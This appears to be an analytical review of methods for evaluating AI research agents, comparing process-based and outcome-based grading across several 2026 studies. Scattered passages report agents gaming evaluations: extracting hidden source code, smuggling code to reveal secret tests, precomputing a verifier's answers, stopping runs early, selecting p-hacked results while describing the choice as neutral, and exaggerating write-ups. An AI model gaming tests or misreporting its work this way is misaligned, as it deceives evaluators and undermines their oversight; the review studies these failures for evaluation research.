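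A good investigation would continue with an update arrow from the hypothesis to a new one, but this graph has none. The agent decided that the simulation might be inaccurate and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway. Software can find this pattern, called "contradiction without repair", by looking for a contradiction arrow with no update or rival hypothesis after it.

The table shows the four main results. The figures for each model are averages across domains.

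| Pattern | Shape in the graph | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | A piece of evidence that no later step uses | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | A hypothesis with no arrow to a test | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revision after refutation | Contrary evidence, then an update to a new hypothesis | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Convergent evidence | One hypothesis with several independent tests | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

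In 71% of trajectories, the agent never updated a hypothesis at all.

### What the percentages count

The 26% figure is easy to misread because it is a share of all trajectories, including those where the agent's first idea was right and it had nothing to revise. Science News overstated the problem when it reported that agents successfully used contradictory evidence only 26% of the time. Unresolved contradictions are a more direct sign of trouble, and they appeared in 23% of trajectories for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

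The 68% for ignored evidence depends on a broad definition of evidence. The labeling instructions count every tool output, which would include a list of files or a message that a file was saved, and a single unused output puts the whole trajectory in the 68%. If an agent has a 95% chance of properly using each output, it has a 64% chance of leaving at least one unused out of 20, and a 79% chance out of 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to make the most tool calls, which may partly explain its high rate.

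The labeling method probably made the agents look worse in other ways too. The labeling model had instructions to leave out any arrow it was unsure about, and missing arrows are how the method identifies ignored evidence and untested claims. The labeling model also saw only 20 messages at a time, so it may have missed cases where an agent used a result much later. When an agent's conversation grew too long for its model's memory, the harness cut older tool outputs to 100 characters, so some agents may have "ignored" evidence they could no longer see.

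Ríos-García and colleagues checked the model's labels. Two experts first used 50 trajectories to refine the labeling instructions. Three experts then reviewed the labels on 25 of the 626 trajectories. They agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time.

However, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged only 0.067 between the experts. The experts marked nearly every label as correct, and people who approve almost everything will agree about 92% of the time by chance. The team therefore preferred an adjusted version of kappa, which came to 0.853. But that version is the raw agreement doubled, minus 1, so it adds no information. We can't tell from these figures whether the labels are that good or the experts approved them too readily. The figures also cover only the labels the model made, so they are little help in estimating how many arrows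 it missed.

The appendix is also inconsistent about how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after refutation. Its table gives 41% of trajectories, but the text introducing the analysis gives 4%.

So the exact rates deserve little weight, though some individual cases are hard to explain away. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the correct one, then guessed at structures one by one without using the list.

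The graphs also leave out much of what a machine learning researcher would want to know. In a graph of the invented optimizer run, a hypothesis leads to a test, the test to evidence, and the evidence to a judgment. A grader might mark the graph down because the agent never revised its hypothesis, but would need the score sheet to see that the agent used one seed or left the baseline untuned.

### Starting from someone else's work

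Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether a good start would help an agent reason better. For tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time, they gave a new agent part of an earlier successful or failed run as if it were its own history. The agent received either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. Software repeated the tool calls so that the agent's environment matched its history.

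In the machine learning domain, receiving one or two steps from a successful run raised agents' success rate, and agents that inherited most of a failed run still succeeded at least 40% of the time. In the planning, spectra and ion tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run. In the spectra and ion tasks, agents that inherited most of a failed run succeeded no more than 12% of the time.

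This last result is the study's best support for the argument from justification. It suggests that when a problem requires real inquiry, agents that start with a wrong approach rarely correct it. In the ion tasks, though, agents have a limited amount of the solution to test, and repeating a failed run's experiments uses some of it up. Some agents may therefore have failed to correct their approach because they had too little solution left.

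The improvement from nearly complete successful runs is less informative, because those runs already contain most of the work needed for the answer. Ríos-García and colleagues write that the bad reasoning patterns persisted even under these conditions. But they report only success rates for this experiment, which can't show whether the agents' reasoning changed.

They also measured reliability, the chance that an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. For the spectra and ion tasks, reliability fell below 5% within four to six attempts. This is a serious practical problem, because a scientist who runs an agent once can't tell a good attempt from a bad one. But low reliability is weak evidence about reasoning, because an agent that succeeds half the time, for whatever reason, will succeed five times in a row only 3% of the time.

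### Do right answers need good conduct?

The biggest difficulty for the argument is that agents ignored evidence most often in the workflow domains, where they performed best. They did so in 82% of trajectories there, compared with 66% in planning and 60% in the inquiry domains. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best overall but ignored evidence far more often than GPT-OSS-120B.

Ríos-García and colleagues would probably reply that workflow tasks don't need much inquiry. They write that the agents reason the same way everywhere, and that this is "adequate for workflow execution" but fails when an agent has to form and test its own ideas. That reply would be reasonable, because an agent following an established procedure can skip the experiments that others have already done to justify it. The broad definition of evidence may also explain part of the 82%, because workflow tasks can produce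 a lot of routine output.

But the reply narrows the claim, because graders should then penalize an untested hypothesis only when the task calls for a test, and someone has to decide when it does. The reply also leaves the central prediction unproven. If good conduct matters for inquiry, runs with fewer bad patterns should reach the right answer more often than other runs on the same inquiry task. Averages over whole domains can't show this, because the domains differ in difficulty and many other ways.

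The other patterns fit the argument somewhat better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its hypotheses after refutation about three times as often as GPT-OSS-120B and was more likely to test the same hypothesis in several ways. With only three models, though, the fit could easily be a coincidence.

The study is also only indirectly about machine learning research. Just one of its eight domains involves machine learning, and the agent's job there is a workflow task that does not resemble deciding whether a new optimizer works: it builds a standard prediction pipeline to reach a target accuracy.

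### Newer models

All three models are old by late 2026. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and the Claude Sonnet 4.5 version from September 2025. No one appears to have repeated the full study on current models, but two smaller studies from 2026 are relevant to its conclusions.

The planning agent in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* recorded no belief updates even though it ran on GPT-5.5, so a much newer model can still skip this step. The same model did record them when it used the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, so a harness can change at least what an agent writes down. The results also depended on the model. GPT-5.5 either reached a verdict on each hypothesis or shelved it, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses open. These results come from only three runs per model on one task.

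*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines failed runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, on two benchmarks. In one, agents try to discover altered laws of physics, and in the other, they try to find the equation behind an enzyme reaction. In about a quarter of the categorized failures, the agent kept believing its hypothesis after recognizing that the evidence conflicted with it. On the physics benchmark, the most common fault was making claims that the agent's own data did not support.

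Yu and colleagues then built a harness called EpiCompass to reduce these faults. It keeps a tree of hypotheses, checks each one against all the results so far, and shows the agent which conflicts remain unresolved. The agent has to review the whole tree before submitting an answer. They tested the harness with three models on these two benchmarks and a third, which also involves altered physics. Unsupported claims and failures to revise became less common, and the agents found more correct answers. Compared with the best competing method, accuracy rose by up to 20% on the first physics benchmark and up to 21% on the enzyme benchmark.

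This is evidence against the claim that harnesses can't repair an agent's reasoning. It also supports the broader case for grading the process, because agents that handled evidence better were right more often on problems with a known answer. Some of the improvement may come from extra computation, though. Every method had the same limit on experiments, but EpiCompass also asks the model to propose four hypotheses at a time, update its beliefs and review its answer. One competing method also proposed four hypotheses at a time and still did worse, so generating more hypotheses is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

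## The case for grading only the result

The agents that used EpiCompass handled evidence better and found more correct answers. A grader could take this as a reason to count only the correct answers. People who favor this approach expect good conduct to raise the score without being graded separately, and they see no harm in odd conduct that leads to a sound result. The grader also doesn't have to decide how research ought to be done.

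### Many routes to a good result

Anthropic advises evaluators not to check that an agent took particular steps in a particular order. Its engineers found that such checks break easily, because agents "regularly find valid approaches that eval designers didn't anticipate". Sahoo and colleagues' scoring method similarly marked down 15 valid but unusual software fixes.

In the invented optimizer run, the log scores 3 out of 10. Based on the score sheet, 28 more training runs would fix the comparison, and an evaluator could do them. If the new optimizer still wins by 0.010 after equal tuning and eight fresh seeds each, the agent's careless comparison hardly matters. If the gap disappears, the claim fails, no matter how tidy the log was. The evaluator still uses the standards on the score sheet, but follows them instead of checking whether the agent did.

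Anthropic's advice is narrower than this. Its guide covers agents of all kinds, including ones that book flights or fix software, where a database entry or a set of tests can show whether the job is done. For research agents, the guide notes that experts may disagree about quality, and it recommends frequently checking language model graders against expert judgment. It also tells evaluators to read transcripts, and says Anthropic's own teams don't take scores at face value until someone has read some.

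The objection to prescribed paths is also weaker against the five elements of conduct. A rule that an agent must run a control still lets the agent choose when and how to run it. The objection applies most strongly to graders who compare an agent's steps with a prescribed sequence.

The case for grading only the result depends on having a well-built test, and tests of the result can also be too rigid. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published computational results. Anthropic reports that the grader had rejected answers such as 96.12 because the expected value was 96.124991…, and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. With those problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

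### A score that luck rarely reaches

One way to build such a test is to make a lucky pass very unlikely. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes 153 runs in which agents based on 18 models tried to speed up the training of a 124-million-parameter language model. The task comes from a public contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, and the score is the number of training steps the model needs to reach a validation loss of 3.28. Agents started from a tuned recipe that took 3,290 steps. The best human claim was 2,600 steps.

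Each agent had a machine with eight GPUs, no internet access, and up to about eight days. To claim a record, it had to do the following:

1. Run a script that trains its recipe eight times, on fixed seeds that the agent can't change.
2. Save a log with the exact source code and all eight losses.
3. Pass a checking program, also locked, which accepts the claim only if the average loss is below 3.27859.

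Prime Intellect estimates that, with a margin of 0.00141 below the target, a recipe would pass by luck alone only about one time in a thousand. If the noise follows a bell curve, the margin is about 3.1 standard errors, which implies that single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.0013. With only one run per claim, a recipe whose true average was exactly 3.28 would score below 3.27859 about one time in seven.

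The test covers several elements of conduct. The eight seeds control for most of the chance variation, and people had already tuned the starting recipe, so the agent can't win by choosing a favorable seed or a weak baseline. The rules were also partly a response to misbehavior in earlier runs, in which models had exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test or had stopped training runs too early.

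Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 came second with 2,920. Anyone with the hardware can confirm that these recipes work by rerunning them, without reading a log.

The odds of one in a thousand apply to each claim, though, so an agent that submitted 100 recipes, each with a true average of exactly 3.28, would have about a 10% chance of at least one lucky pass. A pass also doesn't show which parts of a recipe matter. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a later change had made them useless, but a recipe that still contained them could also have passed.

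The test is also much better at checking recipes than at ranking agents. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model in the same harness were typically about 54 steps apart, while Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising, which makes many of the final records the best of several attempts. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for these effects to explain, but the order of neighboring models may well be luck.

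### What the traces showed

Prime Intellect read the traces too and found that nearly all the models came up with similar ideas. The models differed more in how they ran their experiments.

The noise estimate in the instructions was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that the same recipe with the same seed gives slightly different losses each time, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. The instructions had left this out on purpose. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knew about it could compare two recipes on one shared seed and detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute.

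Weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after one seed, or treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds and used eight only when they expected the extra runs to be worthwhile. They also retried ideas that had failed earlier, since a change that did nothing in one recipe might help in another.

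The agents that ran better experiments generally got better scores, so the outcome score already rewarded their conduct. This supports grading only the result. A strict grader would also have penalized some methods that worked. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that made the recipe worse individually but better together. A grader who required agents to change one factor at a time would have marked it down for that.

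But the scores alone could not have shown why one model beat another. A developer who wants to improve an agent learns much more from "it gives up on ideas after one seed" than from "it needed 3,120 steps". The link between measuring noise and scoring well is also only a correlation, and more capable models may simply do both. (Whether such links hold more generally is a separate question.)

### Experts who know the answer

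Unlike the speedrun, some questions have no number to beat. For these, an evaluator can ask people who have already worked out an answer to judge the agent's work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this with "shadow evaluations" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central question from a paper that was not yet public, then asked some of that paper's authors to review the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem.

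The usual alternative is blind peer review, which is a weak test of quality. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each of ten papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 65%.

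The team ran two shadow evaluations. One was on how language model personas are structured and how to control them. The other was on how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tabular data, no longer resembles its training data. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness, had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and a separate GPU budget.

Both papers were clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". In the TabPFN paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen called that conclusion "a huge leap".

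These grades come from two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. However, the agent had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and had no earlier answer to defend. It raised several of the same objections, including that the personality traits in the first paper were hand-picked, so bias is unlikely to fully explain the grades.

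The reviewers read papers instead of logs, but they objected mostly to how the agent conducted its experiments: which data it chose, how few tests it ran, and what it inferred from them. An expert who grades a paper is therefore partly grading the agent's process, based on the agent's own description of it.

### Why the team read the logs

A score of 1 out of 6 doesn't show what went wrong. The agent might have had too little time or money, the harness might have failed, or the agent might have invented its results. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs to find out.

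- Money was not the problem, because both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model calls unspent.
- Time was probably not the problem either. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never revised its approach after that.
- A bug in the harness forced it to restart the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run. Both runs failed in similar ways, so the team doubts that the bug made much difference.
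- The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the papers. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case.

The logs also showed that the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, even though the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds.

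The team repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and, like the first, produced a paper with experiments that were too small and no new contribution. Its problem with the budget was the opposite of the first agent's, a difference that a grade on the paper would not have shown.

The explanations for the rejections are less certain than the rejections themselves. The team members disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or got stuck on an early idea. They also note that the task required a paper and gave the agents no way to decline, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results.

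### Correcting a result for selection

A third method adjusts afterward for the possibility that the agent may have picked its result from many. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) develops this method for statistical studies in fields such as economics, where the result usually comes with a p-value, the probability of seeing evidence at least as strong as the observed evidence if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so a fair test of a nonexistent effect should produce a significant result about 5% of the time.

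To see how far agents depart from this, the team simulated a 2,000-person trial of a job support program that had no effect on any outcome. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured twice. The team asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets. The rate was 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5.

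Their correction, selective replay, uses the fact that an agent can do the same job again from the beginning, with no memory of the first attempt:

1. The agent analyzes the full data and reports a p-value, called u here, along with its code.
2. Software draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the saved code on each. It sorts them into favorable subsamples, where the p-value is u or lower, and unfavorable ones.
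3. A fresh copy of the agent gets the original instructions and one subsample, and chooses its own analysis. This happens many times for each group.
4. Each copy describes its analysis, then compares it with the original and says whether the two match.
5. The team calculates the share of copies that chose the original analysis on favorable subsamples (a) and on unfavorable ones (b).

The corrected p-value is

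ua ÷ (ua + (1 − u)b).

If the agent picks the analysis equally often in both groups, a equals b and the p-value stays at u. If it picks the analysis more often when the numbers look good, the p-value rises.

The team tried this on data from a well-known minimum-wage survey of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. They asked GPT-6-Luna for the "most statistically compelling finding", and it reported that a higher minimum wage had increased employment, with a p-value of 0.0252. Its copies chose the same analysis on 143 of 1,135 favorable subsamples (12.6%) and 133 of 1,850 unfavorable ones (7.2%). The formula raises the p-value to 0.043. After allowing for the limited number of replays, it could be as high as 0.052, so the finding narrowly fails the team's test.

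The table shows how often analyses were significant before and after correction. The real datasets come from three published studies, with a made-up or shuffled treatment so that no effect could exist.

| Data | Agent's own p-value | After selective replay |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Real data, no effect | 97.1% | 5.9% |
| Simulated trial, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% |
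| Simulated trial, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% |

The correction removes nearly all the excess false findings but also misses some real effects. A researcher who had chosen the right test in advance would have detected the smaller effect 78.8% of the time.

### Why not just read the log?

The replay study also contains some of the best evidence against relying on the log. In an analysis of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna tried six outcomes and wrote that this was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then led with the outcome that had the clearest estimate. In replays, it was 2.42 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result was at least as favorable as the original. A grader who trusted the agent's explanation would have missed that the result influenced the choice.

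Reviewing the finished analyses would not have helped much either. GPT-6.1-Sol reviewed the minimum wage replays and judged 98.5% of the analyses methodologically sound. Each was a reasonable choice on its own, but the agent chose it more often when it gave a good result, and that was the problem.

Counting the analyses in the log doesn't solve the problem, because the count also depends on the data. In the minimum wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses in its run and applied a standard correction for multiple tests, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, its counts ranged from 6 to 194. Replay gave a corrected value of 0.053, so relying on the log-based correction would have meant dismissing a finding that was close to significant.

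Agents' behavior in one setting was also a poor guide to their behavior in another. On the minimum wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to lead with the most significant of the about 30 results it had looked at, and replay showed no sign of selection. But the same model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials. GPT-6-Luna did so in all 34 datasets based on one of the real studies, a trial of a workplace wellness program. Gunsilius and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure selection in each case instead of assuming that a model does or doesn't do it.

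Replay still relies partly on the agent's honesty. It assumes that the agent's code does what the agent says, that the agent describes its analysis accurately, and that the agent can tell whether two analyses match. For weaker models, the team recommends having a stronger model check the matches. Replay also assumes that the original p-value would have been valid if the agent had chosen the analysis in advance, and that no human changed the instructions after seeing results.

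The agent must also choose the same analysis reasonably often. With an instruction as open as "find me something interesting", it may never do so. Even in the simulated trial, 19 of the 99 cases produced no estimate because none of the 640 copies chose the original analysis.

For machine learning research, the main obstacle is that each replay would repeat the agent's training runs. Replaying one eight-day speedrun 240 times would occupy an eight-GPU machine for more than five years.

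### When the result can't be checked

All three methods need something to check the result against. The speedrun has a metric, the shadow evaluations have experts with their own answer, and selective replay has a p-value. Many open-ended questions, such as those in Lee and colleagues' exploratory projects, have none of these. An evaluator could investigate such a question independently, but that means doing the research again.

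Even with a metric and a hidden answer, an evaluator may have to look at conduct to interpret the score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. The final measurement depended heavily on how many of these attempts the evaluators detected and how they counted them, so they could not report a meaningful outcome score without judging what the model had done.

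Without an independent check, the evaluator has only the agent's account of what it found, which can be unreliable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which agents try to invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they have not seen. That technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, recent frontier models achieved at most 15% of the improvement that the human technique gave, and their write-ups made the results sound better than they were.

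The measured improvement exposed the exaggeration, which supports grading outcomes where that is possible. But Epoch AI could measure the shortfall only because it had chosen a problem that people had already solved. On a new problem, readers of the same write-ups would have had to look at the experiments behind them.

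## The case for computing process scores by fixed rules

Two people may grade the same experiments differently, and a language model may give a different grade on a second reading. Some evaluators therefore use formulas to calculate process scores from events in the log, such as test scores, crashes and failed builds. Nobody's opinion of a particular run affects the grade, and anyone with the log can recompute it.

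In an example from *GroundEval* (2026), an agent had to find out whether a colleague had created a certain page in a company's files, and it wrongly answered no. Two language models acting as judges rated the answer 0.90 and 0.85 because it sounded plausible. A fixed rule gave it 0 because the agent had never opened the page that would have proved it wrong. The comparison is a little unfair, since the judges saw only the question and the answer. The rule also works only if someone knows in advance which page matters, and open-ended research has no equivalent of that page.

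### Seven models on 36 tasks

Li and colleagues tried this approach on a large scale. In June and July 2026, they ran seven models three times on each of 36 tasks, for 756 runs, all in the same harness. The tasks involve developing models, speeding up software, solving puzzles and programming GPUs. Each task starts with a program that works but could be much better, and the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve it.

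A program called a verifier scores the result from 0 to 1, relative to the starting version and an expert's solution. It also scores the checkpoints, which are versions the agent saved along the way, so each run has a series of scores as well as a final one.

Li and colleagues use these records to calculate three process scores, each from 0 to 1. Solution Framing is about the directions the agent chose, Execution is about whether its changes worked, and Feedback Control is about how it responded to the results.

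### The three formulas

Solution Framing measures how high the agent's score rose and how soon. Let hᵢ be the best score at or before checkpoint i. The formula uses the first 20 checkpoints, and if a run has fewer, the last value of hᵢ fills the remaining places.

Solution Framing = (average of h₁ to h₅ + average of h₆ to h₁₀ + average of h₁₁ to h₂₀) ÷ 3

Execution covers every checkpoint after the first, which is the starting code. For checkpoint i, gᵢ is 1 if the program runs and, on tasks that test for correctness, gives correct output. Otherwise gᵢ is 0. The number nᵢ is how many times the agent's code failed to build (turn into a runnable program) on the way to that checkpoint. The discount d(nᵢ) is 1 for no failures, 0.85 for one, 0.70 for two, 0.60 for three, and 0.50 for four or more.

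Execution = average of gᵢ × d(nᵢ)

Feedback Control has two parts. The first, A₁, measures how much of its best score the agent kept. If p is the highest checkpoint score and f is the final score, A₁ is f ÷ p, or simply 1 if f is less than 0.01 below p. The second part, A₂, measures how well the agent recovered from setbacks:

1. A dip starts when a checkpoint scores more than 0.01 below the previous one. Call the score before the dip s and the score at the dip v. If the score keeps falling over several checkpoints, that counts as one dip.
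2. The recovery point is the first later checkpoint that gets back to within 0.01 of s, and the recovered share r is then 1. If there is no such checkpoint, the recovery point is the best one from the dip onward. With b as its score, r is (b − v) ÷ (s − v).
3. L is the number of steps from the dip to the recovery point, with a minimum of 1.
4. The agent may also run its own tests between checkpoints. One test per step is free, and extra tests reduce the credit for that step according to the same discount table. D is the average discount over the L steps.
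5. The credit for the dip is r × D ÷ L, and A₂ is the average credit over all dips.

Feedback Control = (A₁ + A₂) ÷ 2, or A₁ alone if there were no dips

### A run with five checkpoints

Suppose an agent is improving a program that trains a small classifier, and it has to build the program before each run.

| Checkpoint | What happened | Score | Best so far | Execution credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
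| 1 | Starting code | 0.00 | 0.00 | Not counted |
| 2 | Better learning rate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 3 | New data loader crashes | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Runs again after one failed build | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 5 | New network design | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The best scores over the first five checkpoints average 0.36. The other 15 places all repeat the last best score, 0.60, so Solution Framing is (0.36 + 0.60 + 0.60) ÷ 3 = 0.52. Execution is (1.00 + 0.00 + 0.85 + 1.00) ÷ 4 = 0.71.

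The verifier scores the finished work separately. If it gives 0.54, A₁ is 0.54 ÷ 0.60 = 0.90. The run has one dip, at checkpoint 3, where the score fell from 0.40 to 0. It was back above 0.39 at checkpoint 5, so r is 1 and L is 2. If the agent ran one test of its own before checkpoint 4 and two before checkpoint 5, the discounts are 1 and 0.85, which makes D 0.925. The credit is 1 × 0.925 ÷ 2 = 0.46, and Feedback Control is (0.90 + 0.46) ÷ 2 = 0.68.

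The crash at checkpoint 3 lowered both Execution and Feedback Control, so the scores are not fully independent. The formulas also depend on judgment calls, including the discount table and the choice of 20 checkpoints. But these choices are the same for every run, and anyone who disagrees with them can change them and recalculate the scores.

### GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

The main argument for these scores is that they can distinguish agents with similar results. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly equal outcome scores and identical scores for Solution Framing, but GPT-5.5 scored higher on Execution and Gemini on Feedback Control.

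| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome score | 0.663 | 0.652 |
| Solution Framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback Control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Scored rounds per run | 10.12 | 2.54 |
| Dips per round | 13.4% | 6.9% |
| Recovery credit after a dip | 61.4% | 32.3% |

A developer might conclude that Gemini needs to write more reliable code and GPT-5.5 needs to respond better to setbacks. The Execution figures support the first conclusion, since Gemini had build errors in 17.6% of its rounds, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.5.

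The second conclusion is much weaker. Gemini made only two or three scored attempts per run, so it had few chances to have a setback, and a run without setbacks gets its whole Feedback Control score from A₁. When Gemini did have a setback, it earned about half as much recovery credit as GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues warn that a short run can score well without showing that the agent can recover from a setback.

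Gemini and GPT-5.5 also progressed differently despite their tie on Solution Framing. Gemini's first attempt earned 83.7% of its eventual best score, while GPT-5.5 started at 45.3% and kept improving. Li and colleagues report these figures alongside the three scores, and readers need them to interpret the scores correctly.

### A composite score

Bansal and Balaji (2026), in *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, combine several measures into a single number. Their dataset contains 558 trajectories from seven models on tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and scientific literature. The score is a simple average of four parts, each from 0 to 1:

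- efficiency, which is 1 minus the number of steps divided by the maximum;
- tool diversity, which is the number of different tools used, divided by the maximum;
- errors, which is 1 minus the number of errors divided by the maximum;
- a measure of entropy, or how varied the agent's behavior was.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had process scores of 0.747, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.724, a statistically clear gap. A language model judged that they had succeeded on 88.6%, 89.3% and 83.9% of tasks respectively, but chance could easily explain those differences (p = 0.38). Bansal and Balaji conclude that the composite process score reveals differences in quality that success rates miss.

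A plain error count would also show most of the difference between Claude and GPT-5.4. Claude made 2.5 errors per trajectory and GPT-5.4 made 0.08. About two-thirds of Claude's errors were mistakes in using tools, such as giving a chemistry database the name of a gene. Those mistakes waste time, but they don't show that the final conclusion was unjustified.

Bansal and Balaji also trained five prediction methods to tell successful trajectories from failed ones, using features such as the numbers of steps, tool calls and errors. None did better than chance. This result deserves limited weight, partly because the study gives 69.3% as the share of the most common outcome, which doesn't match the 87.3% success rate in the data it says it used. The tasks also had little in common with days of machine learning experiments, since half of the trajectories from the three leading models had two steps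 or fewer and the web searches were simulated.

### Progress instead of rigor

The formulas measure whether an agent made progress, not whether its experiments justify its conclusions. Solution Framing is the clearest case because it is computed from the verifier's scores. In a run with five checkpoints or fewer, at least two-thirds of it comes directly from the best score the agent reached. Solution Framing is therefore closer to an outcome score with a bonus for speed than to a measure of how the agent chose its ideas.

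The invented optimizer run, which scored 3 out of 10 for conduct, would do very well on the other two measures, Execution and Feedback Control. Both would be 1 if every training run finished, each learning rate did slightly better than the last, and the agent submitted its best model. Neither formula depends on whether the agent tuned the baseline, ran an ablation or kept other factors the same.

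Good conduct can even lower the scores. Li and colleagues told agents to save the current version before each main experiment, so an ablation would normally become a checkpoint. An agent with a score of 0.60 might remove three components, one at a time, score 0.50 each time, and then restore the full method. The formula counts this as a drop that took three steps to recover from, so Feedback Control falls to 0.67, whereas it would have stayed at 1 if the agent had skipped the ablations.

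Repeated seeds can cause the same problem. If the agent in the five-checkpoint run had tested its last version on five seeds, with a separate command for each, the formula would count five tests instead of two. Feedback Control would drop from 0.68 to 0.64.

The efficiency term in Bansal and Balaji's composite has a similar effect. If the maximum number of steps in that term is their harness's limit of 30, running seven extra seeds at one step each would lower an agent's score by 0.058 through this term alone. That is more than twice the gap between Claude and the other two models. The agent could avoid the penalty by running all the seeds from one script, although the science would be identical. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026), which scores coding agents' runs to select training data, deducts points for long stretches of using a single tool. An agent that runs one seed after another could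 easily produce such a stretch.

Chance also inflates any score built on the best result so far. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, examined existing research runs, including eight attempts at the nanoGPT speedrun. Only 16% of the speedrun experiments that agents called improvements really beat the run's best result. Rerunning the same configuration changed the loss more than most configuration changes did.

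Li and colleagues use the same noise tolerance, 0.01, for every task. Of their four task groups, model development had the highest Execution score (0.985) and the lowest Feedback Control score (0.743). Agents may have handled setbacks worse on these tasks, but training results vary by chance, and some of the dips may be noise. Measuring the noise on each task first, as Jain and Linares did, would help separate the two explanations.

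One of their own examples shows that none of the three formulas checks whether an agent mistakes noise for progress, which a grader of conduct should catch. An agent had to choose training data that would make a small model better at following instructions. It tested its choices on 50 questions, with a standard error of about 0.07. An early score of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model, looked like progress, and the agent spent about eight rounds trying to match or beat it. A full test on 541 questions then showed that training had made the model worse. The agent finally trained on eight examples, which left the model about as good as before, and the verifier scored the result 0.932.

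The formulas don't detect cheating either. Li and colleagues looked at the best solution from each model on each task, 252 in all, and classed 16 as exploiting the test. In one case, Claude worked out how the verifier generated its million pairs of text strings, calculated all the answers before the timer started, and scored 1.0. A shortcut like this runs, gives correct output and keeps its high score, so it gets excellent marks from the formulas. The team used a language model as a judge to find these cases.

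### Why a narrow score may still be worth having

Supporters can accept all of this and still prefer fixed rules. A language model's grade for "rigor" covers more, but a reader who doubts it has no calculation to check. If an Execution score looks wrong, the reader can find the checkpoint responsible. Li and colleagues describe their scores as proxies and advise reading them alongside the more detailed figures.

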